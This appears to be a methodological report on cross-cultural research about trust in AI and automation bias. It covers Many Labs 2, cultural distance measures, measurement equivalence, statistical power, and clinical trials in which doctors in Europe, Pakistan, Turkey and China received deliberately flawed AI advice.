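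The arguments about expertise, deference and the human alternative are about what could happen, so the hospital group should treat them as hypotheses to test. Even good evidence that a characteristic changes how much people rely on the AI doesn't show that it is an effect modifier. That requires an experiment comparing the treatment's effect between groups.

### The dispute over Many Labs 2

Psychologists disagree about how often effects differ between populations, and much of the argument concerns one large project, *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018). It repeated 28 published psychology studies with 15,305 participants in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. Each study was run in about half of the samples. Fifteen of the 28 replications found a statistically significant effect in the original direction. The median effect was 0.15 standard deviations, compared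 with 0.60 in the originals.

The effects varied less from place to place than many people would have expected. For 11 of the 28, the variation between samples was larger than chance would explain, but it was usually modest. *Tau*, the standard deviation of the true effect across samples, exceeded 0.20 for one effect and was near or slightly above 0.10 for eight others. The effects also differed little between more and less WEIRD countries in an exploratory comparison. Klein and colleagues concluded that the size of an effect depended more on which effect it was than on the sample or setting.

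Part of the explanation may be that 13 of the 28 effects failed to replicate, and an effect that doesn't exist anywhere can't vary. Most of the variation was among the largest effects. A tau of 0.10 can also matter more than it seems to. With that tau, an effect that averages 0.15 will lie between 0.05 and 0.25 in about two-thirds of places, so it could easily be several times larger in one country than in another.

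Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* that the project was a poor test of cultural differences. (Their group includes Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, who introduced the WEIRD label.) They accept that the WEIRD comparison was exploratory, but found that 50 articles had cited the project in connection with culture.

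Their first objection is that the samples were culturally alike. Americans made up 39% of the participants, and all recruitment was through universities and MTurk, which tend to attract educated people who are comfortable with computers. On a measure of cultural distance, the average sample was closer to the United States (0.055) than Germany is (0.069). About 16% of the participants were migrants, including 61% at the site in the United Arab Emirates, yet the analysis assigned everyone the culture of the country where they took part.

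They also object to how the project measured WEIRDness. Klein and colleagues scored each country on the five WEIRD traits, combined the scores and split the countries at the mean. This put Chile in the same category as Germany and Sweden but Uruguay in the other, and it grouped South Africa with China and India. Henrich and colleagues had meant the label as a rhetorical device to draw attention to a problem, and had said it did not describe a single scale.

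The most serious objection concerns statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a difference that exists. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues simulated projects like Many Labs 2 with an effect of 0.35 in the United States. Even when the effect vanished in the most culturally distant countries, the WEIRD comparison detected the pattern only 28% of the time. When the effect fell by half there, the comparison detected it 4% of the time. Many Labs 2 itself found a significant difference for 3 of its 28 effects, or 11%.

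Experiments on AI have the same problem. For example, *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) had 2,400 participants in six countries. It could reliably detect effects as small as 0.16 standard deviations in the full sample, but only effects of 0.40 or more within a single country.

The simulations don't show that culture mattered in Many Labs 2. They assume that effects shrink steadily with distance from the United States, which is only one possible pattern. When Schimmelpfennig and colleagues reanalyzed the real data with a continuous measure of cultural distance, the conclusions hardly changed. Based on both theory and earlier evidence, they had predicted cultural variation in four of the studies, and they found it in two. They attribute the weak results to the limited samples, which is reasonable but leaves open whether culture mattered.

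Many Labs 2 is therefore some evidence that a result from American students or MTurk workers will hold for similar people elsewhere. It provides very little evidence about Indonesian nurses, and none of its 28 studies concerned AI advice.

One of those studies also shows how a mechanism can hold even when a replication fails. The original researchers looked at what people in the United States and Hong Kong associate with living in the north or south of a city. Many Labs 2 repeated the study in many other countries. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues point out that there is no reason for the richer part of town to be on the same side everywhere. People in every country could be applying the same rule, that the richer part of town is the good part, and still give opposite answers.

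### Cultural distance as an alternative to the WEIRD label

Ghai (2021), in *It's time to reimagine sample diversity and retire the WEIRD dichotomy*, objects to sorting people into two groups at all, however well WEIRDness is measured, because "non-WEIRD" lumps together most of humanity and hides how varied people's lives are. According to an article from the Association for Psychological Science, comparisons between WEIRD and non-WEIRD samples can also mislead because the samples are often not directly comparable and the comparisons ignore variation within countries.

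Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, propose measuring the *cultural distance* between any two countries. They borrowed the method from genetics and applied it to the World Values Survey, using answers from 170,247 people in 80 countries about their values, beliefs and behaviour. For each question:

cultural distance = (D_total − D_within) ÷ D_total

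D_total is the chance that two people picked at random from the two populations combined give different answers, and D_within is the same chance for two people from the same population. Suppose two countries have equal populations, and 70% of people in one and 30% in the other answer yes to a question. Half of the combined population says yes, so D_total is 0.5. Within each country, the chance that two people differ is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, so D_within is 0.42. The distance is (D_total − D_within) ÷ D_total = (0.5 − 0.42) ÷ 0.5 = 0.16. It ranges from 0, when the same share of people says yes in both countries, to 1, when everyone in one says yes and everyone in the other says no. The overall distance between two countries is the average over all questions.

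The cultural distance from the United States is 0.026 for Canada, 0.080 for Germany, 0.093 for India, 0.115 for Japan, 0.124 for Norway, 0.178 for Indonesia and 0.234 for Egypt. These distances don't match the WEIRD categories, since Norway is further from the United States than India or Japan. Singapore, at 0.038, is about as close as Australia, so a company that tested an American finding there could say it had tested it in Asia, even though the two cultures are fairly similar on this measure.

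The measure has limits, some of which Muthukrishna and colleagues point out. Two countries at about the same distance from the United States can be very different from each other. Sweden scores 0.115 from the United States and Colombia scores 0.102, but they score 0.261 from each other. The scale isn't linear, so a score of 0.2 doesn't mean twice the difference of 0.1. The survey covers much of Africa and the Middle East poorly, and the answers date from 2005 to 2014.

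National scores also hide differences within countries. The average distance between regions is 0.11 in India, compared with 0.01 in the United States. On average, Indian regions differ more from one another than India as a whole differs from the United States, so a sample from Bangalore may not represent people in rural Bihar well.

The bigger problem for research on AI is that the overall score mixes many subjects, such as religion, family and politics, that may have nothing to do with following a machine's advice. Countries culturally further from the United States do tend to score higher on one candidate modifier, *power distance*, which is the extent to which people accept an unequal distribution of power (the correlation is 0.42). This suggests that deference to authority differs between populations, but not that it changes the effect of a warning. Muthukrishna and colleagues note that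 researchers with a theory about which questions matter can calculate distance from those questions alone.

Until someone shows that an intervention's effect changes with cultural distance, the hospital group can't use Indonesia's score of 0.178 to predict how much weaker or stronger the warning will be there. The score is more useful for choosing where to run the next experiment. If researchers believe a warning works everywhere, a trial in Egypt or Indonesia would be a much harder test of that belief than one in Canada.

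## Tell a population difference from a flaw in the comparison

Even an experiment that compares two countries directly may not settle whether people in them respond differently to AI, because the two samples usually differ in more than nationality. Any of the other differences can produce a gap that looks like a difference between populations.

*From OECD to India* (Agrawal, Kandul and colleagues, 2023) is a useful study to practise on because it measures both trust and behaviour and gives enough numbers for readers to check its conclusions. The researchers recruited 351 people on Prolific from countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and 302 people from India on MTurk. About 73% of the OECD participants were in Europe and 23% in North America.

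Participants operated a simulated drone system in either a rescue scenario or a defence against terrorists. They made eight decisions, four with an AI expert and four with a human expert, in random order. Some participants received advice and then decided, while others watched the expert decide and could step in. They had 30 seconds to choose among three options, weighing the expected number of people saved against the chance of saving at least one. The experts favoured each approach half the time and never recommended a poor option, so the experiment can measure how much people relied on the advice but not whether they relied on it too much.

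Afterwards, participants rated how capable and reliable each expert was (*capacity trust*), how sincere and ethical (*moral trust*), and how responsible for the outcome.

### Trust differed more than reliance

These average ratings follow from the paper's regressions, before any adjustment for age, education and so on:

| Rating | India: AI | India: human | OECD: AI | OECD: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
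| Capacity trust | 5.22 | 5.46 | 5.66 | 5.14 |
| Moral trust | 4.99 | 5.64 | 4.35 | 4.98 |
| Responsibility | 4.49 | 5.10 | 2.60 | 4.30 |

On capacity trust, Indian participants rated the human expert 0.24 points above the AI expert, while OECD participants rated the human 0.52 points below the AI. The two differences are 0.76 points apart, with a *standard error* (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 0.08.

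Participants in both samples rated the human about 0.65 points higher than the AI on moral trust. The paper is inconsistent about which sample gave higher ratings overall. In its regression, the Indian participants' ratings are about 0.64 points higher, but its text describes their moral trust as lower. The study is therefore not safe to cite as evidence that either sample gave higher ratings.

The largest gap was in responsibility. Indian participants held the AI, its programmers and its sellers much more responsible than OECD participants did. Both samples rated their own responsibility at almost 6 out of 7.

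Reliance on the AI and on the human hardly differed. Participants departed from the two experts' advice equally often in the OECD sample, and within one percentage point of equally often in the Indian one. However, this measure could easily miss real reliance. Nobody gave a first answer before seeing the advice, and a participant who ignored the experts and always picked the safest option would have agreed with them half the time. In the first defence mission, OECD participants followed the AI 51% of the time and Indian participants 54%, which is barely more than that. (The OECD figure rose to 64% by the fourth mission.)

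### What else differed between the samples

| | OECD sample | Indian sample |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | Prolific | MTurk |
| Average age | 25.4 | 35.0 |
| Women | 57.5% | 23.8% |
| Had studied mathematics | 36.1% | 81.1% |
| Affinity for technology (score) | 4.23 | 4.74 |
| Utilitarianism (score) | 3.92 | 4.83 |

A reader who saw this table without the word "India" would expect the two groups to answer differently. Education differed too. About 52% of the OECD participants had been to university, compared with 92% of the Indian participants whose education the paper lists. (Its education figures for India add up to only 222 of the 302 people.)

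The researchers also adapted the simulation to each sample, using different avatars and Indian or Western names. This probably made the task feel equally natural to both groups, but it means the groups saw slightly different versions.

### What statistical controls can and cannot repair

Agrawal and colleagues repeated their analysis with *controls* to estimate the gap between Indian and OECD participants who are alike in age, gender, education, mathematics, affinity for technology, attitude to risk and utilitarianism. The OECD sample's capacity trust in the AI was higher than the Indian sample's by 0.44 points without the controls and by 0.62 with them. If the model is right, differences in the makeup of the two samples had been hiding part of the gap.

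The controls did not change the 0.76-point difference in preference between the human and the AI, and they could not have changed it even if age were the whole explanation. Each participant rated both experts, and the model assumes that a characteristic such as age adds the same amount to both ratings. If being ten years older adds 0.1 to a person's trust in the AI and 0.1 to her trust in the human, her preference between them stays the same.

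To test that explanation, the researchers would have to add an interaction between each characteristic and the type of expert, so that age, mathematics and the rest could change the preference itself. The published figures allow a rough check. The share who had studied mathematics differed by 45 percentage points. For mathematics alone to account for the gap, people who had studied it would have to differ from other people by 0.76 ÷ 0.45, or about 1.7 points, in their preference between the experts. For gender, the figure is about 2.3 points. Effects that large are implausible for ratings like these, so neither characteristic is likely to explain the whole gap alone, although several together might.

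The panel is a harder problem because every Indian participant came from MTurk and every OECD participant from Prolific. A panel difference of 0.76 points would be enough to account for the result. No control can separate the effect of panel from that of country, because the data include no Indians recruited through Prolific and no Europeans recruited through MTurk. Given how differently the two panels behaved in the studies of AI-written survey answers, the panel is a serious rival explanation.

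Researchers could recruit a third group, of OECD participants on MTurk. If this group answered like the Prolific members, the panel would be a much less likely explanation for the difference. Researchers could also use one recruiter everywhere. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries. Even then, people who answer the same company's surveys in China and Finland may be unusual in different ways.

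Controls can also remove part of a real population difference. If Indian users really are more comfortable with technology than Europeans, a company planning a product for India wants to know how those users actually behave. Adjusting for affinity only tests whether nationality matters among people equally comfortable with technology.

### Translation and response styles

Suppose an Indonesian translation of "I am wary of the system" uses a word closer to "afraid". Nurses who are cautious but not frightened will disagree with it, and so appear to trust the system more than equally cautious Americans do.

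The usual safeguard is *back-translation*. *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version* used it to adapt a 12-item questionnaire on trust in automation. Two psychology researchers translated each item separately and agreed on one version. A bilingual psychologist then translated that version back into English for comparison with the original, and ten other people looked for unclear items.

Talik, Talik and Grassini (2025) decided against back-translation when they adapted a questionnaire on attitudes to AI for Poland. A literal translation can match the original when translated back into English and still fail to convey the intended meaning. They had two psychologists, one of them a professional translator, produce separate versions and agree on the best. This method relies more on the translators' judgment, but lets them use a phrase where Polish has no matching word.

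Using English everywhere replaces this problem with another, since some participants will be reading a second language. Agrawal and colleagues asked participants whether English was their native language but did not control for the answer.

People also differ in how they use rating scales. Some tend to agree with any statement, some favour the ends of the scale and some stay near the middle. If such *response styles* are more common in one country, they can create or hide a gap between countries. All four statements in the questionnaire that Talik and colleagues adapted are favourable to AI, so someone who agrees with everything will seem enthusiastic about it. Adding unfavourable statements makes this easier to detect, since a person who agrees both that an AI is reliable and that it is deceptive may be agreeing regardless of what the statements say.

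Comparing several ratings from the same people can rule out some response styles. If Indian participants rated everything a little higher, ratings of the human and AI experts would rise equally. That could explain the moral trust ratings in the regression, but not the capacity ratings, where Indian participants rated the AI lower and the human higher than OECD participants did. Careless clicking or a preference for the middle of the scale would shrink differences between ratings. This could help explain why the human and AI responsibility ratings differed by only 0.61 points in the Indian sample, compared with 1.70 in the OECD sample, but it could not turn a preference for the AI into a preference for the human. The reversal on capacity trust is therefore the study's best evidence of a real difference between the samples, whatever its cause.

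### Measurement equivalence

A questionnaire has *measurement equivalence* (also called measurement invariance) if its scores mean the same thing in both groups. Psychologists test this with a model of how people answer each item:

answer = starting point + (slope × trust) + error

The starting point, or *intercept*, is how high people tend to answer regardless of their trust. The slope, or *loading*, is how strongly the answer responds to trust. There are four levels of equivalence, each of which adds a requirement:

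- **Configural:** the items group into the same dimensions in both countries.
- **Metric:** the slopes are also equal, so a one-point rise in trust moves the answers by the same amount.
- **Scalar:** the starting points are also equal, so people with equal trust get equal scores.
- **Strict:** the errors are also equally large. Researchers seldom test this.

Even within one language, researchers can be unsure how many dimensions a trust questionnaire measures. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) found that one such questionnaire measured two, trust and distrust, and recommended treating them separately.

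Metric equivalence matters for comparing effects, and scalar equivalence matters for comparing levels. Suppose an item has a slope of 1 in both languages but a starting point of 0 in English and 0.5 in Indonesian. An American and an Indonesian who both have a trust of 4 will score 4 and 4.5, which is a false difference in levels. If an apology from the AI raises each person's trust by 1, both scores rise by 1, so the effects are still comparable. But if the Indonesian slope is 0.5, the same apology will seem to work half as well in Indonesia. *Cross-Cultural Analysis of Volition*, which compares Germany, New Zealand and Bangladesh, treats metric equivalence as enough for comparing relationships between variables and scalar equivalence as preferable for comparing averages.

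To run the test, researchers first fit a model that lets each country have its own slopes and starting points. They then force the slopes to be equal across countries, then the starting points as well, and check how much worse the model fits at each step. When Talik and colleagues compared Poland, the United Kingdom and the United States, forcing the starting points to be equal lowered the main fit index by 0.025, more than the usual limit of 0.010. Average scores were therefore not comparable, even though all three countries are Western and two share a language.

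Results for trust questionnaires are mixed. In *The Influence of Cultural Factors on Trust in Automation*, Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2017) developed an 18-item questionnaire in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey and report that it passed their equivalence tests. In *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) developed theirs in China and the United States, but only some of the starting points matched. In *Assessing the Measurement Invariance of the Human–Computer Trust Scale*, Beltrão, Sousa and Lamas (2025) tested an existing questionnaire, using facial recognition as the example.

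| Study | What it measured | Countries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chien and colleagues | Trust in automation | United States, Taiwan, Turkey | Passed |
| Sun and colleagues | Trust in generative AI | China, United States | Metric, with some equal starting points |
| Talik and colleagues | Attitude to AI | Poland, United Kingdom, United States | Metric for three of four items; not scalar |
| Beltrão and colleagues | Trust in facial recognition | Brazil, Estonia, Malaysia, Mongolia, Singapore | 3 of 10 pairs of countries comparable, after removing two items |

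The three pairs that passed in the last study may have done so partly because the samples were small. Beltrão and colleagues had between 107 and 133 people per country and counted a pair as comparable if the test found no significant difference. Small samples make such a difference harder to detect.

Tests like these are still uncommon. Olpak (2026), in *Contemporary AI attitude scale research*, found 51 studies from 2022 to June 2026 that developed or evaluated questionnaires on attitudes to AI, only four of which covered more than one country. Agrawal and colleagues report no equivalence test for their trust questionnaire. Their comparison of overall moral trust is less secure than their comparison of preferences between the experts, because it requires equal starting points as well as equal slopes.

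Researchers disagree about how much a failed test matters. Some argue that imperfectly equivalent scores can still support valid comparisons, while others argue that the resulting errors are hard to distinguish from real differences. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, reanalyzed a survey of trust in scientists with 69,534 respondents in 68 countries and regions. They found that scalar equivalence did not hold. When they then used alignment, a statistical method that allows for some unequal items, 62 of the 68 places changed rank.

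The typical move was only three ranks, and the broad order hardly changed. Alignment also worked for only two of the questionnaire's four dimensions, so Yang and Ma had to drop the other two. Dropping them without any alignment also changed the rank of 62 places. When Yang and Ma compared aligned and unaligned scores on the same two dimensions, 36 places moved, typically by one rank. A reader could reasonably trust a large gap in such a ranking, but not the difference between 20th and 23rd place.

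A questionnaire can also pass every test and still leave out something that matters in one of the countries. Lin and Gelfand make this argument about trust between people in *Do Conceptualizations and Measures of Trust Reflect a WEIRD Bias?* Standard surveys ask whether "most people" can be trusted, and standard experiments ask people to risk money on an anonymous stranger. Both methods may show little trust in societies where people rely more on close, committed relationships, even though people there trust one another in other ways. As evidence, they report that countries culturally closer to the United States score higher on such measures. That pattern would follow from their argument, but it would also appear if people in those countries really did trust strangers more.

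The equivalent for AI would be a nurse who has no particular faith in the software but trusts it because her hospital or the health ministry approved it. A questionnaire about the software's competence would miss her reason for trusting it.

### Unequal exclusions

Researchers usually exclude people who fail attention or comprehension checks. If more people fail in one country, the remaining samples can differ even if the populations don't.

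Suppose that in both countries 40% of people are careful and follow wrong advice 30% of the time, while 60% are hasty and follow it 60% of the time. The average in both is (0.4 × 30) + (0.6 × 60) = 48%. In one country, everyone passes the comprehension check. In the other, where people are reading a second language, half of the hasty people fail it and are excluded. That leaves 40 careful and 30 hasty people out of every 100, with an average of ((40 × 30) + (30 × 60)) ÷ 70, or about 43%, so the check has created a gap of about 5 percentage points.

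Agrawal and colleagues excluded people who did not understand the simulation but do not say how many from each panel. Sun and colleagues give the number of exclusions, but only for China and the United States combined. A paper should report exclusions separately for each country and show whether the result holds when everyone is included.

Excluding people before random assignment doesn't bias the estimate of a treatment's effect within a country, because the same kinds of people end up in both arms, but it does change whom the estimate describes. Excluding people after they have seen the treatment is riskier, because the treatment may affect who is excluded.

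### Stated trust is weak evidence of behaviour

Surveys often find that people in richer Western countries are less positive about AI. *WEIRD?* (Howell, 2025) analyzed a 2023 survey in 31 countries and found that people in countries with higher education levels and incomes reported less willingness to trust AI applications. This does not show that Western users are at less risk of overreliance, because respondents gave their views on AI in general and did not have to accept or reject a piece of advice. The pattern also concerns differences between countries, so it does not show that more educated people within a country trust AI less.

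The drone experiment shows why that kind of conclusion is risky. A designer who had only the capacity ratings from the questionnaire would have expected OECD participants to follow the AI more than the human, and Indian participants to follow the human more than the AI. The reliance measure was crude and may have missed ways in which the ratings were related to behaviour, but the experiment found neither difference.

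Chien, Lewis and colleagues used a better design for this purpose in *The Effect of Culture on Trust in Automation*. They gave people in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey the same task, varied the automation's reliability and the workload, and recorded both trust ratings and behaviour.

### How many people a comparison needs

Researchers often express an effect as *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary:

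d = (average with the treatment − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

If people's trust ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and a warning lowers the average by 0.6, the effect size is d = 0.6 ÷ 1.5 = 0.40. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, and call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time.

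With n people in each arm, the standard error of d is about √(2 ÷ n). For 80% power, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors. An estimate must reach 1.96 standard errors to be significant, and a true effect 0.84 standard errors above that threshold produces a significant result in four studies out of five. With 100 people per arm, the standard error is 0.14, so the smallest effect the study can reliably detect is 2.8 × 0.14, or about 0.40.

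The estimated difference between the effects in two countries includes the errors of both estimates. With n people per arm, its standard error is √(4 ÷ n), or 0.20 when n is 100. The smallest detectable difference is then 2.8 × 0.20 = 0.56, nearly four times the median effect in Many Labs 2.

| People per arm in each country | Total in both countries | Smallest detectable effect in one country | Smallest detectable difference between countries |
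|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 400 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 200 | 800 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 392 | 1,568 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 784 | 3,136 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

Suppose a warning has an effect of 0.40 in the United States and 0.20 in Indonesia. It works half as well in Indonesia, which a hospital would certainly want to know. An experiment with 100 people per arm has only about a 17% chance of detecting that difference. To have an 80% chance, it would need 784 people per arm in each country. (Experiments in which each person experiences both conditions, like the drone simulation, can often manage with fewer.)

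Many papers skip this comparison and instead test each country separately, find a significant effect in only one, and conclude that the countries differ. Suppose the true effect is 0.40 in both countries and each experiment has 100 people per arm. Each experiment then has an 80% chance of a significant result, so 32% of such studies (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) would find a significant effect in exactly one country and report a difference even though the true effect is the same in both.

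Agrawal and colleagues analyzed reliance separately in each sample. Indian participants departed from the advice 6 percentage points more often in the second mission than in the first, a statistically significant change, while OECD participants showed no change. Each estimate has a standard error of about 3 points, so the 6-point difference between the samples has a standard error of about 4.2. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size, which is only 1.4 standard errors.

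By contrast, the samples probably did differ in how they responded to the type of mission. OECD participants departed from the advice 6 points more often in rescue missions than in defence missions, a significant change, while Indian participants departed from it 4 points less often, which was not significant. The difference between these changes is 10 points with a standard error of about 2.8, or roughly 3.5 standard errors. (One passage in the paper reverses both directions, perhaps because the graph it describes shows departures from advice rather than reliance.) In both comparisons, the paper reports one significant and one non-significant result, so telling whether the samples differ requires subtracting one change from the other.

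Failing to find a difference doesn't show that two populations are the same. The samples' preferences between human and AI advice differed by about 1 percentage point, with a margin of error of 5 or 6 points. A difference of 15 points is therefore very unlikely, but one of 5 is still possible. Researchers who want to claim that an effect is the same in two countries should decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that every difference within the margin of error is smaller than that.

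The hospital group may not need to compare countries. It would need 392 nurses per arm, or 784 in total, to learn whether the warning has an effect of at least 0.20 on its own nurses. Learning whether that effect differs by 0.20 from the effect on Americans would require four times as many people, half of them in the United States.

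## Check automation bias

There is decent evidence that automation bias exists outside the West, but hardly any on whether it is stronger or weaker there. One experiment is enough to show that people in a country follow wrong advice from an AI, but to show that they do so more or less than people elsewhere, researchers have to give both groups the same task, and few have.

### A European benchmark

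In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists sort 50 mammograms into the standard BI-RADS categories for breast images. A supposed AI suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
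|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group, which averaged more than 15 years of practice, got fewer than half the cases right when the suggestion was wrong.

The researchers worked at four German university hospitals and a university in Amsterdam, with funding from the German health ministry. The radiologists were therefore probably in Germany, although RSNA, the publisher, doesn't give their country in its press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

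The table is a poor guide to how often radiologists make such mistakes at work. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that the AI was simulated, that it made far more errors than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The frequent errors may have made the radiologists more careful than usual. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a review that found more automation bias when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

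The radiologists also never worked without the AI, so the 60-point fall among the inexperienced ones combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If they would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40.

### Doctors in Pakistan

The best evidence from outside the West is a randomized trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. They described it in the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) and later published it in a journal.

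In Lahore University of Management Sciences' trial *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken 20 hours of training in using language models and judging their output. For each case, they could choose to consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual resources. Half of the doctors got unaltered recommendations, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to the trial's entry in a clinical trials registry, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should have been able to identify them.

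Three other doctors graded the answers without knowing who had received which recommendations. The average score was 84.9% with the unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint. Accuracy on the doctors' single most likely diagnosis was 90.5% with the unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

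These are averages over all six cases, although only three contained errors:

average harm = (3 × harm on faulty cases + 3 × harm on sound cases) ÷ 6

If the sound cases were unaffected, the harm on the faulty ones was 2 × 14.0, or about 28 points, with an interval of roughly 17 to 39. Scores with flawed recommendations were also more spread out (a standard deviation of 30.5 points, against 19.7), as expected if half of the cases went badly and half went normally. The harm on the faulty cases could be less than 28 points if doctors who noticed an error also ignored good recommendations and so did worse on the sound cases. It could be more than 28 if noticing an error made them check everything more carefully and do better on the sound cases.

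NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT's recommendations. If the errors had no effect on the rest, the harm among those who looked was about 40 points on the faulty cases (28 ÷ 0.7). The harm might therefore be greater in a hospital that puts the AI's diagnosis on every doctor's screen than it was in the trial.

The trial's other registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes the scoring. Doctors earned points for up to three plausible diagnoses, for findings that supported or opposed each one, for the best diagnosis and for sensible next steps. A doctor who fell for the error could still earn many of these points, so the 28 points don't mean that doctors followed 28% of the wrong advice.

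Automation bias also may not explain the whole difference. The trial compared bad advice with good advice, and no group worked without AI. A doctor who ignored a flawed recommendation would still have lacked the help that the other group received. That help may have been small. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points with an interval from −4 to 8. Even if sound advice raised scores by 8 points in Pakistan, 20 points of the 28-point difference would remain. But it could have raised them by more, because the Pakistani doctors received ready-made recommendations.

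The result is still convincing evidence that wrong AI advice can mislead doctors in Pakistan, even those trained to question it. All the doctors had this training, so the trial can't show whether it helped. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) later tested a remedy on 72 doctors. Both groups in that trial received wrong AI advice, so it can't show how much harm the errors do.

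### Radiology residents in Turkey

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment, led from Ankara University, with 20 radiology residents. The residents read 15 fictional breast cases, with mammogram and ultrasound findings given as text. Each case included an AI estimate of cancer risk. Half of the estimates were sound, meaning they agreed with the experts, and half were badly wrong, typically about 41 percentage points away from the sound estimate. No resident saw the same case twice.

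Ten residents in their first three years of training chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan, in 77.3% of cases when the AI's estimate was sound and 45.3% when it was wrong. For cancers, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. The ten residents in their last two years did about equally well in both situations, at 90.7% and 89.3%. They seem to have recognized the bad estimates. On a scale from 1 to 5, their median confidence in the AI was 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong, compared with 4 and 3 among the junior residents.

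Turkish residents near the end of their training resisted the kind of advice that misled European radiologists with many more years of practice. This doesn't necessarily mean that Turkish doctors are less prone to automation bias.

### Why these results don't rank the countries

| | Europe | Pakistan | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 27 radiologists | 44 AI-trained doctors | 20 radiology residents |
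| Material | Mammograms | Written cases | Written breast cases |
| Use of AI advice | Always shown | Optional | Always shown |
| Share of advice that was wrong | 12 of 40, after 10 right | 3 of 6 | About half |
| What counted | Right category | Points for reasoning and diagnosis | Right next step |
| Fall with wrong advice | 60 points (inexperienced), 37 (very experienced) | About 28 on faulty cases | 32 (junior), 1 (senior) |

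Any row between the first and the last could explain why the falls differ. The written cases in the Turkish study seem especially important. They described what the scans showed, so a resident who knew the rules could work out the right answer and see that the AI had contradicted it, whereas a radiologist looking at an ambiguous shadow can't check the AI's answer this way.

Experience also protects more in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans, including some on which the AI marked a bulging blood vessel that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these falsely marked scans as unremarkable without the AI and 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both with and without it. This is close to the Turkish pattern, but in another branch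 of radiology and with real images.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. The three experiments differ in at least task and interface. Accountability could produce a real difference between countries, since a doctor who expects to answer personally for a mistake has more reason to check the AI's output, but none of the experiments tested this.

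Repeating the Pakistani trial in Germany with the same cases, errors and grading would remove most of these problems, but 44 doctors per country would be too few. The Pakistani trial's confidence interval implies a standard error of about 2.9 points. The difference between two such trials would have a standard error of √2 × 2.9, or 4.1 points, so the smallest difference they could reliably detect would be 2.8 × 4.1, or about 11.5 points. If the true harm in Pakistan is 14 points over all six cases, the two trials would reliably detect a difference only if the harm in Germany were below about 2.5 points or above about 25.5.

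### Students in China

In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, Ren (2026) tested 342 undergraduates at a university in Anhui province. The students answered 24 questions on logic, data and the credibility of claims. One group of 114 students answered each question alone, discussed it with ChatGPT for up to three turns and answered again. ChatGPT's final recommendation was right about two-thirds of the time. Ren reports that these students accepted 62.4% of the wrong recommendations.

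That would be a high rate, but the published averages are inconsistent with each other. Ren also reports that the students' final answers matched ChatGPT's recommendation 59% of the time and were correct 72.4% of the time. If they accepted 62.4% of the wrong recommendations, those cases make up 0.624 × 33.7%, or 21% of all answers. ChatGPT must have been right in the remaining matches, which make up 59 − 21 = 38% of answers. The students could also have been right when they rejected a wrong recommendation, which adds at most 33.7 − 21 = 12.7% of answers. That limits their accuracy to 38 + 12.7, or about 51%, far below the reported 72.4%.

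At least one of the three figures must be wrong or measure something other than what the paper describes. If the two figures other than the 62.4% are correct, the students accepted at most about 30% of the wrong recommendations. So the 62.4% is not safe to cite or to compare with a figure from another country. It also includes cases where a student had already made the same mistake before talking to ChatGPT.

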